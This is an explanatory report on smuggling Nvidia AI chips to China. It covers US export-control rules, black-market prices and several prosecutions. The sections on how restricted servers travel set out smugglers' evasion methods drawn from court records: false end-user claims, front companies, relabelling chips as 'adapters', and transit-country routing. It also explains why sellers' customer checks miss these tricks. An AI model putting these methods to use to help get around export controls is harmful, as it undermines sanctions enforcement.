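# AI chip smuggling and how small server orders become large computing clusters abroad

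## Which chips are restricted and how AI servers are normally sold

AI chip smuggling is the physical movement of advanced AI processors into a country in breach of export controls. Most of the documented trade goes to China, and most of it involves chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI work. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022, citing the military uses of advanced AI. Chinese companies have continued to get computing power from these chips, sometimes through smugglers and sometimes through arrangements that US law allowed or left unclear.

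### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. AI chips developed from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which draw images for video games, and they are good at doing many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia groups its chips into generations. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, the H100, H200 and H20 to Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to Blackwell. Rubin is the newest generation.

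Customers usually buy these chips installed in AI servers, computers that typically hold eight of them along with ordinary processors, memory, cooling and network ports. A server with B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States in spring 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in Benzinga's *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit*. A cluster is many such servers networked to work on one job.

Training a large model requires so much arithmetic that it needs a cluster. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of H100 time to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. That would take a single H100 about 3,500 years and an eight-chip server about 440 years. With 16,000 chips, roughly the number Meta used, it takes around 80 days.

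The model would not fit on one server during training either. It has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training tunes, and common training methods keep about 16 bytes of working data for each, or 6.5 terabytes in total. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the data takes about 80 chips. The chips divide the model and the text among themselves, compute a small correction to the parameters, exchange results over the network and repeat. Running a finished model is much less demanding. Many can run on a single server, so even a small lot of diverted servers is useful.

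### How US rules measure a chip

US rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. Data sheets usually count the two separately already, so one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

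The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion, but 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800, because multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed a chip gains from handling shorter numbers. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* puts the B300 at 14,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives about 56,000, or three and a half times the H100's result.

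TPP can also be added up across machines. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule on remote access applies above a total TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. But TPP doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although its larger and faster memory makes it better for many tasks.

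### The controls from 2022 to 2025

Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* (The Economist, 2025) describes how Nvidia designed a chip to comply with the first version of the rules. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits at once, one on computing power and one on how fast the chip moves data. The A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market, with the computing power of an H100 but slower links to other chips, which kept it just inside the rules.

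In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, dropped the data-speed test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under control, and a further test of computing power per area of silicon covered some smaller chips. The rule also added a worldwide licence requirement that depends on where the buying company has its headquarters, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

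Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its TPP is only about 2,400, but its fast memory suits it to running models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which was in effect a ban. But in July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August it did so in return for 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

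The rules for the rest of the world also kept changing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers and set quotas for about 120 of them, including Singapore and India. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Wire China points out that on the same day the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, its case against a US-based operation that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China.

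### What Nvidia may sell to China in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the H200 decision into a regulation on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse a licence. It now judges applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits cover the H200 and older chips but exclude Blackwell and Rubin.

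| Chip | Approximate TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | Only with a licence |
| A100 | 5,000 | Only with a licence, case by case |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | Only with a licence, case by case |
| B300 | 56,000 | Banned |

The Federal Register lists the conditions of a licence. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. Sales to military buyers remain banned, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network. H200 chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes, also pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

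In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China had meanwhile imposed its own restrictions. In August, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent received their first deliveries under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

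Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive six days later, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), but by early December there was still no news that shipments had resumed. It is legal to sell the H200 to the ten Chinese companies that Washington has approved, but nobody appears to be shipping it to them.

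Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far below any plausible price for an H200. Either most of the stored chips do not appear in that quarter's revenue or the estimate is too high.

### From chip designer to end user

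Nvidia designs its chips and TSMC manufactures them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips then reach end customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which build the chips into complete machines. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. Distributors are wholesalers that seldom deal with end customers, and only a few are large, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Resellers are far more numerous, mostly small, and scattered around the world.

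A company that wants four servers for its own data centre often asks a local reseller for a quote. The reseller orders from a distributor or server maker, a freight company carries the machines, and an installer may set them up. Each firm deals with its immediate customer and may know little about the one after that. The end user, the organisation that operates the chips, can be three or four sales away from Nvidia. Under US law, Nvidia is responsible for a later diversion only if it had "knowledge" of it.

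Nvidia does not publish how its sales divide among these channels. The closest public figures cover where it sends its invoices, which is a poor guide to where the chips end up. Beven reports that Singapore accounted for nearly 18% of Nvidia's revenue by mid-2025, making it the company's second-largest market after the United States, while China's share had fallen from about 22% before the controls to 13%. Nvidia says that many clients pay through Singapore but take delivery elsewhere, and that fewer than 2% of the chips sold there are delivered locally. Multinational companies commonly buy equipment this way, so an invoice to Singapore for servers going to a third country does not by itself look suspicious.

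Small orders are easy to overlook because the business is so large. Nvidia expected to sell more than six million AI chips in 2025. An order of ten servers contains 80 chips, about 1/75,000 of that total.

### Smuggling, hidden ownership and renting

The ways Chinese users get access to restricted Nvidia chips differ quite a bit in how the law treats them, though news coverage tends to call them all smuggling.

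In smuggling proper, a front company or reseller buys servers for a declared destination, and someone then moves them into China without the licence that US law requires. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had built a new model with thousands of chips that had been taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that the story "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not comment.

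A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary or partner in another country and keep them there. The sale may still be illegal even though no chip enters China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the company itself operates elsewhere. A buyer may therefore have a motive to hide who owns it. The licence requirement did not lapse when the US stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, according to guidance of 31 May from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), though some sellers may have thought it did. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* also describes the requirement as fully in force.

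Chinese ownership alone does not make a chip purchase inside the United States unlawful, because a domestic sale is not ordinarily an export. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026) identified two Nvidia customers in California as Chinese-owned. Whether the restrictions apply in such cases depends on where the chips go next and who uses them.

A Chinese company can rent computing power instead of buying servers. A data centre in, say, Malaysia owns the servers, and engineers in Shenzhen log in over the internet. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told the news agency AFP that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". That was broadly true of renting until November 2026, when BIS began requiring a licence for large-scale remote access. It was already out of date for purchases, because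 the headquarters rule had made the buyer's identity matter three years earlier.

The same servers can move from one category to another. A Malaysian company might rent its machines to a Chinese customer for a year and then sell them to someone who ships them to Shenzhen.

### Prices inside China

Buying and selling restricted Nvidia chips inside China is not illegal, because the controls are American law and China does not enforce them. The hardware review outlet GamersNexus interviewed Chinese middlemen, users and repair shops for *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) and concluded that what Washington sees as a black market is, in China, "just a market". A trader in Shenzhen can thus advertise servers that an exporter in California could be prosecuted for shipping there. Beijing separately limits H200 imports, but those limits apply at the border.

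Traders' margins have grown sharply. In mid-2025 an industry executive put the markup on banned chips at 30 to 50%. Late that year a B300 server sold for about 4 million yuan (some $570,000) in China, compared with around $500,000 in America. By spring 2026 the Chinese price had reached about 7 million yuan ($1 million), almost twice what American buyers paid. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* attributed the rise to a crackdown on smuggling that coincided with a rush for chips. Demand was strong, with use of the models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba up as much as six- or sevenfold since December. Buyers who could not afford a server were renting one for up to 190,000 yuan a month.

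The shortage spread to old equipment. By June, servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, had tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan (about $82,000) (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*), and some buyers were adapting gaming cards instead. B300 machines passed 8 million yuan that month. On 9 November, the reported price was $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). By 26 November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

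The last figure is the top of a range of asking prices, and buyers may well pay less. Still, if a server costs $550,000 in the United States and sells for even $2.8 million in China, more than $2 million is left for the people who get it there. Tighter enforcement probably reduces the number of servers that arrive, but it also raises the reward for each one that does. The price alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

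## How restricted servers travel from a seller to a buyer in China

From October 2024 to May 2025, Hao Global, a small company in Houston, bought Nvidia chips in the United States for customers in China. The operation is unusually well documented because the company's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, has admitted his part and an undercover agent spent about a week in May 2025 dealing with people who wanted a seized shipment back. According to *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Justice Department's announcement of Operation Gatekeeper, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

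Four other prosecutions show how the stages of the journey vary. Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty, but the accounts below of what the other defendants did are allegations.

| Case | Goods | Route | Court status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston, 2024–25 | Orders for over 7,000 H100s and H200s, about $160 million | New York, Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong; later Canada | Hsu and company: guilty pleas, October 2025. Two other men: not-guilty pleas, trial postponed in June 2026 |
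| Janford Realtor, Tampa, 2024–25 | 400 A100s shipped; 10 computers with H100s and 50 separate H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles area, 2023–24 | Servers worth over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Indictment of the owner, Greg Lui, September 2026 |
| Singapore server fraud, 2023–24 | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, then unclear | Fraud charges against three men, February 2025 |
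| Taiwan B300 case | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; direct | Charges against nine people, August 2026 |

The $160 million figure for Hao Global mostly reflects what Hsu ordered. The Wire China, citing his plea agreement, reports that he initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about that sum. A Commerce Department agent put his actual purchases at at least $60 million in the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Fanyue Gong, one of the two men awaiting trial. Agents also stopped some of the shipments, so the value that reached China may be well below $160 million.

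### The customer and the front company

Hsu's first customer was a company in Shenzhen that is not named in the court documents. The second was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. On paper, one person owns it, but The Wire China found signs that a Shenzhen company called Shengda controls it. Fortune Global's website was set up with a Shengda email address, and a supplier described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda, which specialises in data centre logistics, did not respond to questions.

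American officials have little chance of noticing a deal at this point because the customer breaks no Chinese law, the parties negotiate in private messages and no goods have moved. But the messages can later become evidence. In a separate case over servers ordered in the names of Thai companies, one defendant allegedly told another, in capitals, not to mention anything about China, according to court records cited by Fortune (2026).

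The customer next needs a buyer that an American seller will accept. Hao Global was a weak candidate. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*).

Janford Realtor looked like an even less likely buyer of AI chips. According to the indictment described in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), the Tampa company never took part in a property deal and instead found customers in China and bought chips for them. After the arrests, the local US attorney asked what a realty company was doing "sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand" (FOX 13 News, *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*). Janford's supplier, an electronics distributor in Alabama, should have noticed the mismatch between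 the buyer's name and the goods, but prosecutors allege that the distributor's owner was part of the conspiracy.

A front company can also have a real business. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) found that the website of Greg Lui's company, Earthmade, advertised a wide range of servers based on Super Micro machines. A manufacturer would have had no reason to wonder why such a company wanted servers. Prosecutors say the stated destination of the servers was false.

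### The purchase

Hsu placed his first order with Lenovo in October 2024, buying 60 H100 baseboards for a total of $10.8 million. A baseboard is the circuit board that carries the eight chips in a server, so the order included 480 chips at about $22,500 each. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States.

That lie kept the sale out of the export control system at first, because Lenovo needed no licence to sell within the United States and had no export declaration to file. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

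The second order, in January 2025, was for 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, totaling $55.6 million. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, the first for 32 baseboards.

Lui's alleged method was similar. *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), a report by the local news site MyNewsLA, describes his January 2024 purchase order to an American manufacturer for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. Prosecutors say that he and others gave manufacturers documents with false end users and destinations. At that order's price of about $280,000 per server, the $300 million in the indictment would buy more than 1,000 servers.

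Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The charge is fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The government said that an anonymous tip had led to the investigation and that the servers, supplied by Dell and Super Micro, had gone on to Malaysia. It did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

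A seller's employee may help an order through. The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) cites a document in which prosecutors in Keelung say that company staff must visit any customer buying more than eight high-end servers. The prosecutors describe an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang as the "key figure", responsible for authorising the release of the B300 chips. Two of the other defendants worked for Super Micro, and some allegedly set up fake websites and falsified customer information.

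### Payment

The front company had to receive money from China without appearing to act for a Chinese buyer. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Much of it passed through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, but some came directly. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on the second order.

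Banks can see transfers like these, and American banks have to report suspicious ones. A company with almost no assets that receives millions from abroad and passes them on within days should stand out. But international payments for computer equipment are common, and a bank usually can't tell what is inside the boxes or whether the declared end user is real. Lenovo, for its part, received its deposit from an American customer.

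Dennis reports that Janford's owners collected $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. That amount is plausible, since the US government later valued a different batch of A100s at about $7,800 per chip, which would make Janford's 400 worth about $3.1 million. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024, over half the total value of the alleged scheme. Because that money came from Malaysia, the servers' supposed destination, it would have matched the false paperwork.

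### The declared destination

The US government normally gets its first record of a shipment just before the goods leave the country. An exporter or its shipping agent must file a declaration called Electronic Export Information for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for cheaper goods that need a licence. The declaration lists the goods, their export control classification and their destination.

Until recently, a smuggler could often describe the goods correctly and lie only about the destination. In 2023 and 2024, servers of the kind Lui bought needed no licence for Malaysia or Singapore. When his 27 servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, the packing list indicated that they contained chips that could not go to China without a licence. The papers omitted only the onward trip to China, so an inspector who opened the crates would have found the goods they described, on a permitted route.

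Hsu's first shipment also went smoothly. In November 2024 an international courier collected the chips from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. But in February 2025 BIS agents intercepted the first part of his second order when he tried to export it through Atlanta.

The rules have since become stricter. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A shipment like Lui's would now need a licence application, which officials could examine before the servers left. Smugglers might choose another country or disguise the goods, as Hsu's associates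 did after Atlanta.

### New labels

After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York. The American company that ran them took its instructions from a Chinese logistics company, whose orders typically gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents.

Gong, who owned a small technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not seem to exist. The warehouse company knew the workers as engineers who came to test and inspect the goods. Gong organised them in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April 2025 a member of the chat reported that they had finished all 60 units. If each unit was a baseboard, as the agents believe, the group had disguised up to 480 chips in one day.

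The new labels and shipping papers described the chips as adapters, adapter modules or contactor controllers. From 12 March to 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company filed declarations for "adapter" exports to Canada, stating that the goods needed no licence and leaving the classification blank. The declared final destination was an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. The exporter was supposedly a company in Colorado, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. Its contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

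These declarations listed a freight facility as the final destination, which is odd, and a quick check would have raised doubts about the exporter. But agents searched the records in May 2025, around the time someone told them about a warehouse full of Nvidia chips. Before that, a few pallets of adapters bound for Toronto would have been easy to miss among the country's other exports. The declarations were more useful for tracing the shipments afterwards than for stopping them.

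In the separate Super Micro insider case, prosecutors allege that some servers travelled on to China in unmarked boxes. Smugglers can repackage servers this way abroad, after the machines have left the United States under an accurate description.

### Transit

Goods sent through a transit country get a new sender and new papers. Customs officers there enforce their own country's law, which may not treat an onward shipment to China as a crime. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors say, 50 servers reached China through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan that helped with those eight. The other 16 went directly from Taiwan to China.

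The 74 servers are a small part of Nvidia's sales, but each holds eight B300 chips. Together, those 592 chips have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 2,100 H100s. The remaining 56 servers never left Taiwan.

The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Benlin Yuan, the other defendant awaiting trial in Houston, gives an example of how quickly a declared destination can change. A Singapore company had bought 85 A100s from a retailer in Massachusetts. In late May 2025 they were in the Virginia office of Yuan's employer, an IT company with a parent in Beijing. An employee there told federal agents about the A100s and sent photographs.

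On 2 June a carrier took the chips to a warehouse in New Jersey that normally handles only imports. Agents visited the next day and found false labels on the boxes and a packing slip that listed a company in Germany as the buyer. A man who worked for the Shenzhen technology company had registered that German company at a consulate in China, using his Chinese passport. By 6 June the paperwork listed a different buyer, in Taipei, and the chips were booked to fly there via San Francisco. BIS detained the chips, worth about $663,000, that day and opened all 26 boxes four days later.

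Officials in a transit country sometimes learn where goods ended up. Prosecutors say that in March 2024 an associate of Lui's told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. A grand jury indicted Lui two and a half years later. News reports on the indictment do not explain why the associate sent the email or whether the official passed the information to the United States.

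### A seized shipment

On 10 May 2025 a representative of the American warehouse company told agents that 14 pallets bound for the New York shipping company were in New Jersey and that 26 more were on the way. Two days later an undercover agent watched two workers replace the labels. One of them told him in Mandarin that it was for "export purposes". BIS removed the goods on 13 May.

The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One man, whom The Wire China links to Fortune Global, offered him $1 million for their return, about 3% of their value. The man wanted the chips inspected first, and Yuan allegedly arranged for six people to do it, at least four of them employees of his company. According to the complaint, another member of the group asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not mention China or where the goods were going, and he agreed.

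The inspectors checked the boxes on 27 May while undercover agents watched. Their list included 91 H200 baseboards, which would hold 728 chips, along with A100s and other equipment. The $1 million then arrived in an account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS agents detained the shipment, which they valued at $30.3 million.

Yuan and employees of the Beijing parent company then discussed how to explain the goods to BIS, according to the complaint. They considered presenting Yuan's company as the customer and creating the missing contracts and invoices. One planning document warned that a Colorado company they might name as the seller was a shell that could not withstand scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. It also warned that naming a Singapore company instead could lead BIS to that company's international bank records. Yuan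 pointed out that some of the dates would not fit. The group seems to have understood that false papers can pass a routine check but are much harder to defend once investigators compare them.

The same document listed 100 H200 cards that belonged to "another owner". An invoice on one of the pallets named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s, perhaps the same ones. So the warehouse probably served several customers, and some of its goods came from suppliers with no connection to Hsu.

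Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News. The court had set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. The case against Gong and Yuan became harder to prosecute after Washington began allowing some H200 sales to China. In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to give the defence internal White House communications about the change and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The judge withdrew the demand on 15 June and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

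People with inside knowledge were important in several of these investigations. The warehouse representative and the employee in Virginia helped agents find goods in the United States, and an anonymous tip started the Singapore case. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of two former employees in Taiwan. Neither Gerut nor Kovar reports how investigators first learned of Janford or Earthmade. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that BIS should be able to pay people who report violations, perhaps with a share of the penalty.

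### Resale and the final buyers

The court papers contain much less about what happens once the chips are in China. Reselling them there is legal, and the trader who orders a shipment may not be the company that will use the chips. If Hsu's $55.6 million order had reached China and sold at the 30 to 50% markup an industry executive described in mid-2025, it would have brought in roughly $17 million to $28 million more than it cost. The people who handled the money, labels, warehouses and transport would all have needed a share of that difference.

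Fortune Global's customers remain unknown. Yuan's parent company, Beijing Asiacom, provides data centre services to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, and one of its employees called Fortune Global a "best friend". The smugglers therefore had contacts in the mainstream data centre business, but this is not evidence that any of those four companies ordered the chips.

In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says that Lui allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. The published details of the 27-server shipment mention only a buyer based in China. It is not yet clear what evidence US authorities have for the official's broader claim.

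Smaller buyers are easier to identify, because public institutions in China publish records of what they buy. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, and would fill seven servers. The institutions bought them through companies without the proper credentials, as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars. A reader who looked only at a contract's title or total value could easily miss them.

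Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, according to C4ADS. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that shipments on the scale of Hao Global's were unlikely to supply the largest training clusters but might go to research institutions or military users that run simulations on smaller ones. Nvidia disagrees about military users, saying that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military needs. The purchases that C4ADS found suggest that institutions with defence ties are not satisfied with domestic chips, but they do not show that the armed forces used Nvidia chips.

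C4ADS also looked at trade data from Southeast Asia and at who owns Megaspeed, a large Singapore importer of Nvidia hardware. In the data, it found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. That is close to the price of one of Lui's servers, so many of the shipments may have contained only one or two machines.

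C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. A search like this would have missed Gong's pallets, because their papers described the contents as adapters.

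## Why sellers' customer checks let false buyers through

Alan Hao Hsu got Hao Global's first order past Lenovo's compliance team by lying about the end user. In a know-your-customer check, a seller examines who a buyer is, who owns it and whether the purchase fits its business. These checks can catch careless buyers and those the US government has already named. They are much weaker against a buyer with a prepared story, because the buyer supplies most of the information.

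### What a server maker checks before a sale

A server maker first checks the buyer's identity. Avellar and Grunewald describe the usual practice as mostly collecting documents that show the company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and finances. Some sellers compare these with the local business register, which can confirm that a company exists but may not show who controls it.

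The buyer may then sign an end-user certificate, which names the organisation that will operate the servers, states their location and purpose, and usually includes a promise not to re-export them without permission. The signature makes it easier to punish a buyer who lied and helps the seller show that it acted in good faith, but it doesn't verify the buyer's statements.

Next, staff or software compare the names on the order with US government lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Other lists cover sanctioned parties, people who have lost their export privileges, military end users, and companies that BIS has been unable to verify. The seller looks up the names that the buyer supplies, and a company registered last month is unlikely to be on any of the lists.

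The seller also has to watch for what BIS calls red flags, signs that the goods may be going somewhere they should not. BIS's examples include a customer reluctant to discuss the end use, a product that does not fit the buyer's business, and a freight company listed as the final destination, as on the papers for the "adapters" bound for Toronto. In May 2025 BIS added signs specific to AI chips, such as a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the servers.

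The seller applies to BIS for a licence if the destination or the location of the buyer's headquarters requires one. Other departments, including Defense and State, can review the application, and officials may have intelligence that the seller lacks. But they begin with the seller's description of the deal, which is based largely on what the buyer told the seller.

| Check | Where the information comes from | What it can miss |
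|---|---|---|
| Company documents | The buyer, sometimes a public register | The real owner |
| End-user certificate | The buyer | Any false statement |
| List screening | Government lists, searched for names the buyer gives | A new or unlisted company |
| Red flags | The seller's own observations | A buyer with a plausible story |
| Licence application | The seller and buyer, plus government information | Sales that need no licence |

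Many sales, including most inside the United States, never reach the licence stage. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), citing a CBS News investigation, reports that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States later leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Export rules apply when such chips leave the country, but by then the original seller is no longer involved.

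A licence doesn't settle every worry about a customer either. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 chips to companies with links to the Chinese military after the Commerce Department approved the sales (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). If so, the problem in those sales was the government's decision, since officials could have refused them.

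Some checks depend less on the buyer's word. A seller can call the named end user on a number it found independently, visit the data centre, or ask for the electricity contract and confirm it with the power company. All of these take time, and a reseller filling an order for four servers may decide they are not worth the trouble.

### What the law expects a seller to know

A company that exports a chip without a required licence can face a civil penalty even if it did not know it needed one. But if someone further down the supply chain diverts the chip, the earlier sellers are liable only if they had "knowledge".

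US export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. A company has knowledge if it is certain that something is true or will happen, or if it is aware that this is highly probable. Investigators can infer such awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others.

Unless there are red flags, BIS's guidance lets a seller rely on what the customer says, with no general duty to verify it. Once a red flag appears, the seller must inquire. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a seller also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use.

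Suppose a Malaysian reseller orders ten servers and supplies a certificate naming a local data centre. If nothing looks odd, the seller can ship. If the reseller's purchasing manager mentions customers in China, the seller has to find out more before shipping. If its sales director responds by telling staff to stop asking such questions, a court could treat the company as having known the answer.

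Criminal liability requires wilfulness, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors therefore rely heavily on private messages, and it is hard for them to prosecute a seller who asked the customary questions and accepted the answers. The maximum criminal sentence is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. Civil penalties can reach about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

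The knowledge standard is reasonable because a wholesaler can't follow every computer it sells for the rest of the machine's life. But it gives sellers little reason to do more than the minimum checks. A deeper check costs money, may lose the sale, and may turn up a fact that makes the company liable if it sells anyway.

### Four sales that each look lawful

This example is invented, but companies of each kind exist in the trade. It is set in 2024, when most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia could still receive AI servers without a licence. An American server maker sells 20 servers for $280,000 each, or $5.6 million in total. The servers then change hands three more times.

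| Sale | Buyer | What the seller finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distributor in Singapore | A large, long-standing customer |
| 2 | Reseller in Malaysia | A registered company with years of trade in computer equipment |
| 3 | Small cloud company in Malaysia | A real data centre and a signed end-user certificate |
| 4 | Dealer in used equipment in Malaysia | A registered local company that is on no US list |

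The cloud company runs the servers for three months, loses its main customer and sells them to the dealer. The dealer is a front company for a trader in Shenzhen and ships the servers to China without a licence. That shipment is the only step that is clearly illegal. If the dealer has a hidden Chinese parent, the fourth sale, from the cloud company to the dealer, needed a licence too, but the cloud company doesn't know the parent exists.

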